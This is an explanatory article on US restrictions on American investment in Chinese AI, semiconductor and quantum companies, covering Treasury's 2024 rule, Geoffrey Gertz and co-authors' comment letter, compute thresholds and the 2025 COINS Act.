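# Geoffrey Gertz on US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and chips

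## Who is Geoffrey Gertz, and what do the US investment rules cover?

Since 2 January 2025 the United States has banned American investors from making certain investments in Chinese companies that work on artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors or quantum technology, and has required them to report certain others to the Treasury Department. Policymakers use the term "outbound investment" for money that US persons put into companies or projects abroad. Geoffrey Gertz, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has analysed the rules since the Treasury drafted them in 2024, mostly with colleagues.

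Gertz studied the politics of foreign investment for years before it became part of AI policy. His Oxford doctorate, finished in 2016, was about American diplomatic interventions to protect US assets overseas. He then worked at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, first as a post-doctoral fellow and from 2018 as a fellow. His curriculum vitae from that time, the Brookings Institution's *Geoffrey Thomas Gertz*, lists articles on commercial diplomacy and on whether investment treaties keep disputes out of politics, as well as a chapter on home governments' measures toward foreign investment, a category that includes outbound restrictions. In 2019 he and the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman explained in the *Washington Post* why the US government was forcing a Chinese company to sell the dating app Grindr, a case involving Chinese investment in the United States.

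Gertz was a senior adviser at the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, where he covered digital regulation and cross-border data flows. He also covered emerging technology and digital policy as director for international economics at the White House, a joint appointment of the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. CNAS (2024) announced his arrival as a senior fellow on 23 April 2024, two months before the Treasury published its draft rule.

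Gertz's biographies do not show whether he worked on the August 2023 executive order that the rules come from. The CNAS announcement, Just Security's *Geoffrey Gertz* and Lawfare's *Geoffrey Gertz* do not mention the order or give the dates of his White House service. His portfolio was close to the order's subject, but that is not evidence that he helped write it, and readers have no grounds for treating his later analysis as an insider's account.

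### The gap the rules address

Export controls restrict the sale of listed goods, software and know-how. They generally do not cover an American venture capitalist who buys a stake in a Chinese chip designer, finds it a chief engineer, introduces it to customers and, by investing, attracts other funds. This help may let the company reach its goal sooner, even though no controlled item changes hands. The US Treasury Department (2023) argued in an August 2023 fact sheet that such investments undermine export controls by helping China produce at home the technologies that the US already refuses to sell it.

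President Biden (2023), in *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, listed the "intangible benefits" that investors bring besides money: standing and prominence, managerial assistance, investment and talent networks, market access, and easier access to further financing. The order also rests on the claim that China removes the barriers between civilian and military industry, so that helping a commercial firm can end up helping the armed forces.

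The government's case for the rules rests on a plausible account of how investment works, but it has not published a measurement of how much American investors have sped up Chinese technology. The order is worded cautiously, stating that countries of concern "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" US investments and that some investments "may" accelerate sensitive work. When the Treasury later weighed costs against benefits, it estimated that reporting and record-keeping would cost roughly $3.5 million to $8.3 million a year. It gave no figure for the security benefit, which it called difficult to quantify.

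### From the 2023 order to the final rule

The 2023 order is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict economic dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Biden declared such an emergency on 9 August 2023. The emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued it beyond 9 August 2026.

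The order told the Treasury to write regulations with two tiers, but did not itself ban any deal. The regulations would require investors to report investments in technologies that "may contribute" to the threat, and would ban investments in technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat. An annex listed one country of concern, China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

The Treasury then held two public consultations. On the day of the order, it published an outline of its thinking and asked for comments. It received 60 letters, many from business associations, which mostly wanted clearer definitions, consistency with other federal programmes and a narrow scope. The Treasury published the draft rule on 21 June 2024 and received more than 40 letters, including one in which Gertz and four co-authors asked for changes. It issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, and the rule took effect on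 2 January 2025 as Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### One deal, step by step

The rule, set out in the US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), is long, but an investor can work through it in order. Suppose a venture capital firm organised in Delaware wants to buy a tenth of a start-up in Shenzhen that trains AI models.

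The rules apply to US persons, a term that covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, entities organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. The Delaware firm is a US person, and it could not avoid the rules by investing through a Cayman Islands subsidiary that it controls. A US parent must take all reasonable steps to stop such a subsidiary from making a banned investment, and must report any reportable investment the subsidiary makes. An American executive at a foreign fund may not knowingly direct a banned deal, but can step aside and let others decide.

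The rule also covers only certain kinds of deals. These include share purchases, convertible debt, joint ventures, some stakes in foreign funds, and building or buying operations in China that will do listed work. An ordinary bank loan doesn't count unless it gives the lender a share of profits, a say in choosing directors, or similar rights.

The target of the investment must be a covered foreign person. In the main case, this is a person or company of a country of concern that engages in an activity listed in the rule. A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, principal place of business or legal seat in China, or if Chinese persons hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. The Shenzhen start-up plainly qualifies as Chinese. A firm based anywhere, such as a holding company, is also covered if it has a stake or board seat in, or contractual control over, Chinese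 companies engaged in a listed activity, and more than 50 per cent of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses is attributable to them.

These tests are hard to apply to some companies. The AI start-up Manus, for example, moved its legal home from China to Singapore. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the American firm Benchmark Capital's investment in Manus.

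The investor then has to find out what the target does. Under the rule, knowledge includes actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability that something is true, and "reason to know". The Treasury may decide that an investor had reason to know something if it failed to make a reasonable and diligent inquiry. The Delaware firm would therefore question the start-up about its models and customers, seek written warranties, search commercial databases and treat evasive replies as a warning sign.

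If the activity is on the list, the deal is a covered transaction, either banned or reportable, unless an exception applies. The main exceptions follow from the rationale about intangible benefits:

- Publicly traded securities and shares in registered funds, such as index funds, are exempt, since their buyers seldom supply advice or contacts.
- A limited partner (LP), an investor who puts money into a fund without managing it, is exempt if the commitment is $2 million or less, or if the fund has promised by contract not to use that money for a covered deal.
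- Investments under binding commitments from before 2 January 2025 may go ahead, and so may a buyout of all the Chinese owners if the company then ceases to be a covered foreign person.

The exemptions for traded securities and LPs do not apply if the investor obtains rights beyond standard minority shareholder protections. Our Delaware firm can use none of these exemptions because it is buying privately held shares directly. It could apply for a national interest exemption, which the Treasury grants or refuses deal by deal.

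Apart from that application, the government does not decide on transactions in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* contrasts this with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that examines individual foreign investments coming into the country. Under the outbound rule, investors classify their own deals. They must abandon a banned deal, but they may close a reportable one and file a notification within 30 days afterwards, giving the price, the stake, the commercial reasons and a description of the target's listed activities. The Treasury may reply with questions or send only an electronic receipt.

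Investors who break the rules face a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell a banned stake.

The Treasury assumed in its cost estimate that 180 investors would submit 318 notifications a year. It received about 100 in roughly the first 21 months, according to the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The Treasury deliberately guessed high, so the shortfall does not by itself mean that investors are hiding deals.

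### What triggers a ban or a report

The Treasury considered covering whole sectors, but in 2024 it chose to list specific activities instead, reasoning that covering whole sectors would have a much higher economic cost.

| Field | Activities that trigger a ban | Activities that trigger a report |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Chips at or above the performance limits in export-control category 3A090.a (advanced AI chips); chips for use at or below 4.5 kelvin | Any other integrated circuit |
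| Chip fabrication | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or less, or with non-planar transistors; NAND memory with 128 or more layers; DRAM at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less; some chips of special materials or for extreme cold | Any other integrated circuit |
| Chip packaging | Advanced (2.5D and 3D) packaging | Any other packaging of integrated circuits |
| Chip tools | Design software; equipment for volume fabrication or advanced packaging; items made only for extreme ultraviolet lithography | None |
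| Supercomputers | Machines with advanced chips and at least 100 double-precision or 200 single-precision petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet | None |
| Quantum | Quantum computers and their critical components; sensors for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use; networks for linking quantum computers, secure communication or those same state uses | None |
| AI, by use | Systems designed only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Other systems designed for such uses; systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots |
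| AI, by training compute | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations |

The rules for chips depend on how advanced the technology is. US investors must report an investment in a Chinese company that makes simple chips for washing machines, but they are barred from investing in one that makes 14-nanometre processors. Quantum technology has no reporting tier, so all investments covered by the rules are banned.

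Any reportable activity also becomes grounds for a ban if the company doing it appears on one of several US government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named firms, or the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies.

AI is harder to classify because the same model can write advertisements or help pick targets, so the rule sorts systems partly by purpose. It bans investment in a company developing a system that is designed solely for the military or that the company intends the military to use. If military use is only one of the functions the system was designed for, investors must report the investment. Investment in a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model for its own internal, non-commercial work is generally neither banned nor reportable.

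However, a model's purpose is easy to disguise, and a general-purpose model may have no meaningful declared purpose. So the rule also sets thresholds for compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which apply whatever the model is for. Compute is a rough measure of capability, but outsiders can often estimate it.

### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, days before the rule took effect. Its technical report gives the two figures that the standard estimate needs. The model uses about 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) for each token, or fragment of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Hence:

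6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek V3's training compute was about 33 times the reporting threshold and a third of the threshold for a ban. On compute alone, an American could buy a private stake in DeepSeek but would have to report it. V3 also exceeds the lower ban threshold of 10^24, but that one covers only models trained mainly on biological sequences, which V3 was not.

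V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them at a time. The formula should include only the active parameters, because the rule is based on the number of operations and idle parameters perform none. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly suggest that the rule bans the investment. The estimate leaves out some arithmetic, including later rounds of training, but it would have to be too low by a factor of three to change the result.

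Compute is only one of the tests. The same investment would be banned if DeepSeek's AI had a military purpose or if the company were on one of the government lists. It would also be banned if any other DeepSeek model exceeded 10^25 operations, because the rule applies to whatever AI systems the company develops.

The thresholds may not last, because on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new regulations under the COINS Act, which put the programme into law in December 2025. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that they would ban investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system". Rhodium Group attributes the change to AI advancing too fast for any single benchmark to keep up. The proposal would make the DeepSeek investment a banned deal rather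 than a reportable one. However, it is not retroactive, and the law firm Wiley's alert, *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), confirms that the existing rule stays in force until the Treasury finalises the new regulations, which the statute requires by 13 March 2027.

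## What did Gertz and his co-authors want changed, and what did the Treasury do?

The Treasury now proposes to rewrite a rule that Gertz and four colleagues criticised when it was still a draft. In August 2024 they sent the Treasury a list of changes they wanted, *Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* (Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Gertz's co-authors were Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who had written with him about Grindr; Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank; Emily Kilcrease, who directs Gertz's programme at CNAS; and Ngor Luong of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They wrote in a personal capacity and listed their names alphabetically, so the letter doesn't show who contributed which idea.

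Gertz joined a project already under way. His four co-authors had all signed an earlier letter on the Treasury's first outline. Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues (2023) submitted that letter, *Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies*, seven months before Gertz arrived at CNAS.

In the summary and introduction to the 2024 letter on the CNAS website, Gertz and his co-authors state each recommendation in a sentence or two and leave most of the supporting argument to the full letter, so some of their reasons have to be inferred. Their influence is also hard to trace, because the Treasury answered the comments in the preamble to the final rule without naming who had made which point. The CNAS podcast *Derisky Business* covered the final rule on 4 November 2024, but without a transcript, the episode can't be used as evidence of what Gertz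 thought of the rule.

### The five principles behind the letter

The authors judged the draft against five principles that Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease (2022), in *Sand in the Silicon*, had proposed for any outbound investment programme. It should:

- target the transactions that carry the highest national security risk;
- be clear to private firms, which have to apply it first;
- avoid duplicating CFIUS reviews, export controls, sanctions lists and the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking;
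- stay within what the responsible agencies can administer;
- make it easier to talk to allies about adopting something similar.

The five authors thought the draft fitted these principles closely, and they mostly asked for adjustments. The principles support a narrow, manageable rule, but several of the adjustments would have widened it or given investors more to do.

Business associations also commented, including the US Chamber of Commerce in *US Chamber Comments Outbound Investment NPRM Treasury* (2024). The National Foreign Trade Council, a lobby for American exporters and investors, pressed for further consultation on the main elements of the programme and asked for a study of how far money from other countries would replace American money (NFTC 2024). Gertz and his co-authors saw the same danger, which they called backfilling, but wanted the Treasury to go ahead while seeking support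 from allies.

### Which AI systems should count

The draft would have banned investment in companies developing AI exclusively designed, or intended, for certain uses. It also proposed alternative compute thresholds above which a ban would apply whatever the use. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues accepted the basic approach and welcomed these definitions as stronger and clearer than those in the 2023 outline. They also suggested refinements, which they do not specify in their summary.

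American companies doing business in China were less comfortable with it. The US-China Business Council (USCBC 2024) wanted the Treasury to clarify "intended use" and "exclusive use", give examples of banned deals, and publish technical criteria that companies could check against facts. An investor can find out what a model does more easily than what uses its developer hopes to sell it for. Other commenters wanted to drop the use-based tests from the reporting requirement and keep only the compute threshold.

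The US Treasury Department kept both, reasoning that a system can matter to national security because of its purpose or because of the sophistication that heavy training implies. It also refused to exempt whole sectors. One commenter had warned of harm to investment in healthcare, education and agriculture, but the Treasury believed that a model trained above the reporting threshold could contribute to military or surveillance work whatever sector it came from.

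The Treasury did clarify two things. First, a company "develops" an AI system if it substantively modifies someone else's, for instance by removing the safeguards. Second, if a developer combines several smaller models, or trains one model on what another has learned, the total compute includes the training of all of them. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^24 operations to train a compact model on the outputs of a larger one that took 9 × 10^24. Neither figure reaches the ban threshold of 10^25, but the total, 1.1 × 10^25, does. This closes an obvious loophole, but the investor will have trouble working out the total if the larger model belongs to another company that keeps its training figures secret.

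### Do fixed compute thresholds age well?

Adding up compute doesn't help when developers learn to get better results with less of it. Gertz and his co-authors do not raise this problem in their summary, and they did not make the calculation here.

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, a capability that took 10^25 operations when the rule came into force in January 2025 would take, t years later:

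10^25 ÷ 6^t operations

That gives about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. The figure falls below the reporting threshold of 10^23 after roughly 2.6 years (log 100 ÷ log 6). By the middle of 2027, a Chinese company could build a model as capable as those the rule banned Americans from financing in 2025, and the compute test would not require Americans to report an investment in that company.

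The rate is an estimate and may change, and Chinese developers may not benefit fully from every improvement, but the direction is fairly certain. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. This is a problem for investors who must rely on such estimates because the developer publishes nothing.

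Fixed thresholds also cover more and more models of no special interest. A small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, already reaches 10^23 operations (6 × 7 billion × 2.4 trillion). In time, even a model well behind the best could exceed the threshold for a ban.

The Treasury could lower the thresholds every year to keep up with gains in efficiency, but that would cover even more ordinary models. Raising them to spare ordinary models would let more capable ones through. The tests based on use don't go out of date like this, but they depend on intentions, which a developer can hide. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal to cover every AI system would avoid this tradeoff, but it departs greatly from the first of the five principles.

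### Naming companies instead of technologies

An entity-based restriction applies to named companies, whatever technology a deal involves. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues welcomed the one in the draft as a complement to the technology restrictions, but they expected it to have "limited practical impact" and recommended ways to expand it.

The rule's design suggests why they were sceptical. A company's place on a government list only turns a reportable investment in it into a banned one, so it has no effect on companies outside the activities the rule covers. For example, a Chinese shipbuilder might be on the Entity List because it builds warships, but develop no chips, quantum devices or AI. Under this rule, an American could buy a private stake in it without telling the Treasury.

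The Treasury could not easily have fixed this alone. The 2023 order defines a covered foreign person as one engaged in activities involving the listed technologies, so a ban on investing in the shipbuilder would probably have needed a new order. Gertz and his co-authors acknowledged that some of their suggestions would require changing the order or using other legal powers. The final rule still defined covered foreign persons by their activities.

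The Investment Company Institute, which represents the fund industry, also asked the government to publish a list of covered companies, but its aim was to spare investors from each having to investigate every target (ICI 2024). The US Treasury Department refused, arguing that such a list would change constantly and would miss young companies that officials had never heard of. Investors might assume that any company not on the list was safe and stop investigating, and companies on it might restructure to get off. A list could also mislead investors, because an investor is allowed to buy a few publicly traded shares in a company but not a controlling stake. The Treasury also argued that people about to put money into a start-up generally know more about it than the government does.

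These are good arguments against letting a list replace investors' own inquiries, but they are weaker against an expanded entity-based restriction. Such a restriction could supplement the activity test and use lists the government already maintains. A company missing from the lists would still have to pass the activity test.

### Limited partners: $10 million in a $100 million fund

The rule deals with Americans who invest as LPs in foreign funds, since American funds are themselves subject to the rules. It applies if the LP knows, when committing the money, that the fund will probably invest in Chinese companies in one of the three sectors, and the fund then makes a covered investment. If the rule bans that investment, the LP has broken the law.

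The draft offered two versions of an exemption. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Takes Next Step on Implementation of Outbound Investment Regime* (2024), one would have exempted passive investors who supplied no more than half of the fund's assets, and those who supplied more if they secured a binding promise that the fund would avoid banned deals. The other would have exempted commitments of up to $1 million. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues read the promise more narrowly, as covering only the American investor's own capital, and they wanted it to cover all the fund's money.

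Suppose an American pension fund supplies $10 million of a $100 million fund run from Singapore.

| Version | Is the pension fund exempt? | What may the manager do with the other $90 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, half-of-assets version | Yes, with no promise, because it supplies only 10 per cent | Anything |
| Draft, $1 million version | No | Anything, but the pension fund answers for covered deals |
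| The authors' proposal | Only if the manager promises to make no covered deals at all | Anything except covered deals |
| Final rule | Only if the manager promises not to use the $10 million for covered deals | Anything |

Now suppose the manager plans to put $20 million into a Chinese designer of advanced AI chips and $80 million into other investments. Under the final rule, the manager can assign the American money to those other investments. The pension fund then has no stake in the chip designer, but the designer still gets its $20 million because the American money frees up other investors' money.

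Under the authors' version, the manager must choose between the chip deal and the pension fund. If the manager gives up the deal, an American commitment of $10 million has blocked an investment twice its size. If the manager turns the pension fund away, the remaining $90 million can still finance the deal. The stronger promise works only when the manager values the American investor more than the Chinese deal. The weaker promise can also stop a deal. If the pension fund supplied $90 million of the $100 million, only $10 million would be left for covered deals, too little to finance the chip designer as planned.

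The US Treasury Department adopted the version of the promise that covered only the LP's own capital and left its wording to the parties. It described the exemption as a way to give LPs clarity. Yet elsewhere in the preamble, it rejected an exemption for Chinese companies that do only a little covered work, because it saw no way to confine the benefits of American backing to the harmless parts of a business. A fund raises much the same problem, because a well-known American investor lends its name to the whole fund, which may help the manager raise money for every deal. The Treasury could reply that passive investors bring few such benefits, but on its own reasoning, Gertz and his co-authors had the stronger argument.

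Investors were unhappy for the opposite reason. In Torres Trade Law's *Outbound rule released experts say regime could also impact US companies*, David Plotinsky, a partner at the law firm Morgan Lewis, called the LP exemption perhaps the final rule's biggest "disappointment". He thought most investments would exceed the $2 million limit that applies without a promise from the fund.

### Buying out Chinese owners

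The draft exempted Americans who bought out Chinese owners, because this reduces Chinese control. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues wanted to extend the exemption to deals in third countries that leave Chinese investors with less than a majority stake, so that the company no longer counts as Chinese.

Suppose a chip-packaging firm in Malaysia counts as Chinese only because Chinese investors own 60 per cent of it. An American company offers to buy 25 per cent from them, leaving them with 35. The final rule exempts a buyout only if the American company buys all 60 per cent. But if a Japanese company bought the 25 per cent, the firm would no longer count as Chinese, and Americans could then invest in it freely, provided it had no other ties that brought it under the rule. Gertz and his co-authors proposed a change that would have let the American company buy the 25 per cent itself. One objection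 is that the remaining Chinese owners could still learn from their new American partner, but the rule already accepts that risk in any firm where Chinese investors hold a large minority.

USCBC wanted the Treasury to change the ownership test itself by no longer adding different owners' stakes together, so that a firm with three unrelated Chinese shareholders holding 20 per cent each would not count as Chinese. Failing that, it suggested exempting small stakes. This would have freed many more deals from the rules than Gertz and his co-authors' proposal, including deals that left Chinese ownership unchanged.

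The US Treasury Department did answer a related complaint from a commenter, who warned that covering companies outside China because of their Chinese subsidiaries could block investments that draw chip suppliers away from the Chinese market. The Treasury replied that when a company depends financially on Chinese firms doing covered work, help for the company is likely to reach those firms. That is a fair reason to cover a holding company whose money comes mainly from China, but it gives little reason to stop an American from taking control away from Chinese shareholders in Malaysia.

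### Companies that change direction

Young companies often change what they do. An American might invest in a Chinese maker of logistics software in 2025 and find a year later that it is training large AI models. This matters because Americans were the main overseas investors in China, mostly through venture capital, although their investment had fallen substantially, as Bauerle Danzman (2024) told a congressional commission on China in *Statement for the Record*.

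Under the US Treasury Department's draft, investors' liability depended on what they knew at the time of the deal, so they were not liable if a company later changed direction in a way nobody could have foreseen. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues wanted investors to report such changes so that the government would at least know about them, but did not propose punishing investors or forcing them to sell.

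The final rule contains no such duty. An investor who later discovers a fact that was already true at the time of the deal, and that would have made it a covered transaction, must tell the Treasury. But the US Treasury Department confirmed that an investor need not sell because of a change that happens after the deal. Such a change affects only the investor's later transactions, which include buying shares in the next funding round and converting a loan or option acquired since January 2025 into shares. Venture investors had asked for protection for conversions, because they might lend to a harmless start-up and later find that they could not convert the loan. The Treasury refused because it thought a general exemption would open a large loophole, and it suggested that investors obtain promises about the company's future activities. It was more lenient to lenders who hold shares as collateral,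 who may seize the shares if they did not know, when they made or bought the loan, that the company was doing covered work.

This leaves a gap where the rationale for the rules is strongest. An American who already holds ordinary shares in the logistics company can keep advising its managers and introducing them to customers while they build AI models, without having to report anything. The scope of the Treasury's powers may partly explain this gap. One commenter had argued that IEEPA does not allow the government to regulate the sharing of information. The Treasury answered that the rule regulates transactions, and that giving a company access to expertise or professional networks is not in itself a covered transaction. A company's change of plan isn't a covered transaction either. A reporting duty would also have forced investors to keep monitoring companies long after the deal, although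 a venture capitalist with a board seat would usually know about a change of plan anyway.

### What the government may do with the reports

Bauerle Danzman and colleagues also asked the Treasury to clarify the limits on how the government would use the information investors report. They don't explain why in the summary, but one possible concern is that a report could hurt the investor who files it. An American who reports a lawful investment in a Chinese chip designer gives the government a description of the designer's work. If officials used that description to put the designer on the Entity List, the investment would lose value.

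The purposes that the US Treasury Department gave for reporting in the final preamble are compatible with this. The Treasury said reports would show trends in each sector and the flow of capital, inform later policy, and help officials decide whether to use existing legal powers or take new action against the threat. Some commenters had asked the Treasury to drop reporting, one of them arguing that it would do nothing about the threat. The Treasury defended it as a way to see what investors were doing while interfering less with the market than a ban would.

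A promise never to use the reports against Chinese companies would have defeated part of the reports' purpose. But investors classify their own deals under this programme, and those who fear the consequences of a report have a reason to read the definitions narrowly. Clear limits, such as on which agencies may see a report, would have reduced that incentive and still let the Treasury study the overall pattern.

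## Why did he want Congress to act, and what did it enact?

The Treasury could not have made every change that Gertz and his co-authors wanted, because it had to work within the 2023 order. In their August 2024 letter, Bauerle Danzman and colleagues also asked Congress to write the order's powers into statute and fill any gaps left by relying on IEEPA. They asked for enough money and staff to run the programme, support from the intelligence agencies, and outreach to allies. Congress had paid for similar work when it expanded CFIUS in 2018, and the authors thought this had been effective.

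They noted that legislation was outside the scope of the consultation, gave it only one paragraph and did not name the gaps. Kilcrease argued the case more fully in testimony to a House subcommittee and to a congressional commission in 2024. The reasons that follow come from her testimony, which she gave in a personal capacity. Gertz signed the same letter and hosts a podcast with her, but he did not sign the testimony.

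### What IEEPA allows and where it falls short

In her January 2024 testimony, *Principles and Policy Options for Designing Better Investment Barriers*, Kilcrease told the subcommittee that IEEPA gives the president sufficient authority to restrict outbound investment. The Congressional Research Service notes that this authority includes voiding a banned deal.

Gertz worried that the restrictions might not last, since a new president can rescind a predecessor's order without asking Congress. A fund manager planning investments over ten years could not know whether a ban would outlast the president who ordered it.

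She also objected to treating a long rivalry as an emergency. Presidents had used IEEPA against many threats from China that were serious but perhaps not the kind of emergency the law was meant for. She called this "mission creep" and cited research by the Brennan Center, a legal institute, which warned that Congress had almost no check on how presidents used the law.

An executive order also cannot provide funding. Kilcrease wanted Congress to work out what the programme would need, as it had for CFIUS in 2018. She proposed creating a Treasury office outside CFIUS, which was already under strain, and having the Director of National Intelligence provide threat assessments. She repeated these arguments to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that May, in *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy* (2024).

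None of this identifies a deal that the government cannot stop under IEEPA. One possible gap is advice, which the rule does not restrict in itself. A new statute could have restricted it even for Americans who bought no shares. But the letter's summary does not mention advice, so this is only a guess at what Gertz and his co-authors had in mind.

### Four designs for a law

Codifying the order was one of several options. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes four designs in the bills before Congress. They would have set very different rules for the Delaware firm that wants a 10 percent stake in a Shenzhen AI start-up.

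| Design | Bill | What the Delaware firm would face |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | H.R. 3136, a National Critical Capabilities bill | A government body examines the deal and may block it |
| Reporting | S. 2678 | The firm tells the government about the deal but may go ahead |
| Bans by sector | H.R. 6349, from Michael McCaul and Gregory Meeks | The firm drops the deal if the start-up's AI work falls under the ban |
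| Bans on named companies | H.R. 760 | Nothing, unless the start-up is on a sanctions list |

Case-by-case review would let officials weigh the facts of each deal, but it would require a large staff. A reporting requirement would be cheap to run but wouldn't block any investments. The House was mainly divided between the other two designs. Its Foreign Affairs Committee, which McCaul chaired and on which Meeks was the senior Democrat, wanted bans by sector, while its Financial Services Committee preferred sanctions on named companies.

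McCaul and Meeks made their case at a January 2024 hearing, *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might*. Peter Harrell, who had worked on international economics in the Biden White House, gave the example of SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company. Americans were investing in it as early as 2017, but the US government only understood in 2019 that it was helping with surveillance in Xinjiang, so a list of banned companies would have come too late. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under Trump, added that Chinese firms use shell companies to evade controls. He thought the government had put only 68 companies on its list of banned investments since late 2020, a tiny fraction of those working for the Chinese military.

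McCaul and Meeks had chosen the witnesses, and neither witness defended a system based only on lists. Still, the SenseTime example is a strong argument, because the rules are meant to stop Americans from helping companies while they are still young and obscure.

Bans by sector depend on good definitions. Harrell told the committee that regulators would have to separate the "high-end models" that worried the government from customer-service chatbots. He was confident they could, because they had done the same for chips. Less than three years later, the Treasury proposed to drop this distinction and cover every AI system.

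### Feddo's case for sanctions instead

Thomas Feddo had led CFIUS operations as a Treasury official and spent seven years at the Treasury's sanctions office. He testified at the same hearing as Kilcrease. In *Statement of the Honorable Thomas P. Feddo*, Feddo (2024) opposed both the 2023 order and a new body to review deals.

He argued that if Americans don't invest, Europeans, other Asians or the Chinese government can provide the money instead. Restrictions therefore have to be justified by the advice and contacts that come with American money. But data on American venture capital in China were thin, and they did not show how much of it brought useful advice or went to companies that mattered to the military. The government would be acting on this limited knowledge by setting up a slow, expensive and secretive review body that could make arbitrary decisions.

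The order did not create such a body, but Feddo thought it would still need a new bureaucracy and many new definitions. In its first outline, the Treasury had asked the public 83 questions, some about the most basic terms. He also thought a president should not set up this kind of programme by executive order. He wanted Congress to establish what the gap was first and then legislate.

Feddo wanted Congress to authorise sanctions, which banks and companies already know how to follow. Sanctions would also encourage Americans to sell stakes they already held. His best point is that sanctions could stop American consultants from selling a Chinese company the same advice that an investor might give it. If the advice is the danger, it makes little sense to restrict venture capitalists who provide it but not consultants who sell it.

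Kilcrease agreed that passive money was easy to replace, so she wanted to target "smart money", investment that comes with business know-how. She would have widened an existing list of Chinese military companies to ban all investment in them, but she urged restraint with full blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's assets and cut off almost all dealings with it. She cited CSET research showing that American venture capitalists were active in Chinese AI start-ups, though most investors were Chinese. The research shows that there was American money to restrict, but not that the investors' advice made much difference.

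Harrell's SenseTime example is a better reply to Feddo, because officials cannot sanction a start-up they have never heard of. But one of Feddo's options would cover unknown start-ups, because it would apply to any company in China developing technology that would be subject to export controls if the company were in the United States. Investors would still have to find out what each company does, which was one of his complaints about the order. The option would also miss technologies too new for export controls, which Kilcrease thought the programme might need to include.

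Feddo and Gertz's group agreed that a statute was needed, but Feddo considered the order itself a serious mistake, while Gertz and his co-authors commended it.

### Trump keeps the order

The new president, Donald Trump, did not rescind the order. On 21 February 2025, seven weeks after the rule took effect, he issued a memorandum called the America First Investment Policy. It directed a review of the order that would "consider new or expanded restrictions" on investment in China, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Announces America First Investment Policy*. Heifetz notes in *Trump's Investment Policy* that the memorandum did not itself change any rule. The memorandum said the administration would consider adding biotechnology and other strategic sectors.

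The memorandum also went beyond venture capital, raising the possibility of restricting investment by university endowments and, according to The Conference Board's *New US Policy Affects Inbound Outbound Investment*, pension funds. The Economic Policy Institute's *Presidential Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* notes that the memorandum covered portfolio investment, such as buying shares on a stock exchange, as well as direct investment. This differed from Kilcrease's idea, because a pension fund that holds a few shares in a large Chinese company gives it no advice, and other buyers can easily take the fund's place.

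### What the COINS Act contains

Congress passed the COINS Act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. McCaul and Meeks had tried and failed to get their own bill into the defence bill two years earlier. The main part of the Act, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), adds a new title to the Defense Production Act, so the programme no longer depends on an emergency.

The Act applies to five sectors: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, meaning vehicles that travel at more than five times the speed of sound. McCaul had named the same five at his hearing. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to China as countries of concern. The Treasury decides which technologies within each sector are subject to an investment ban and which to a reporting requirement. It can also add sectors after consulting Congress and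 the public.

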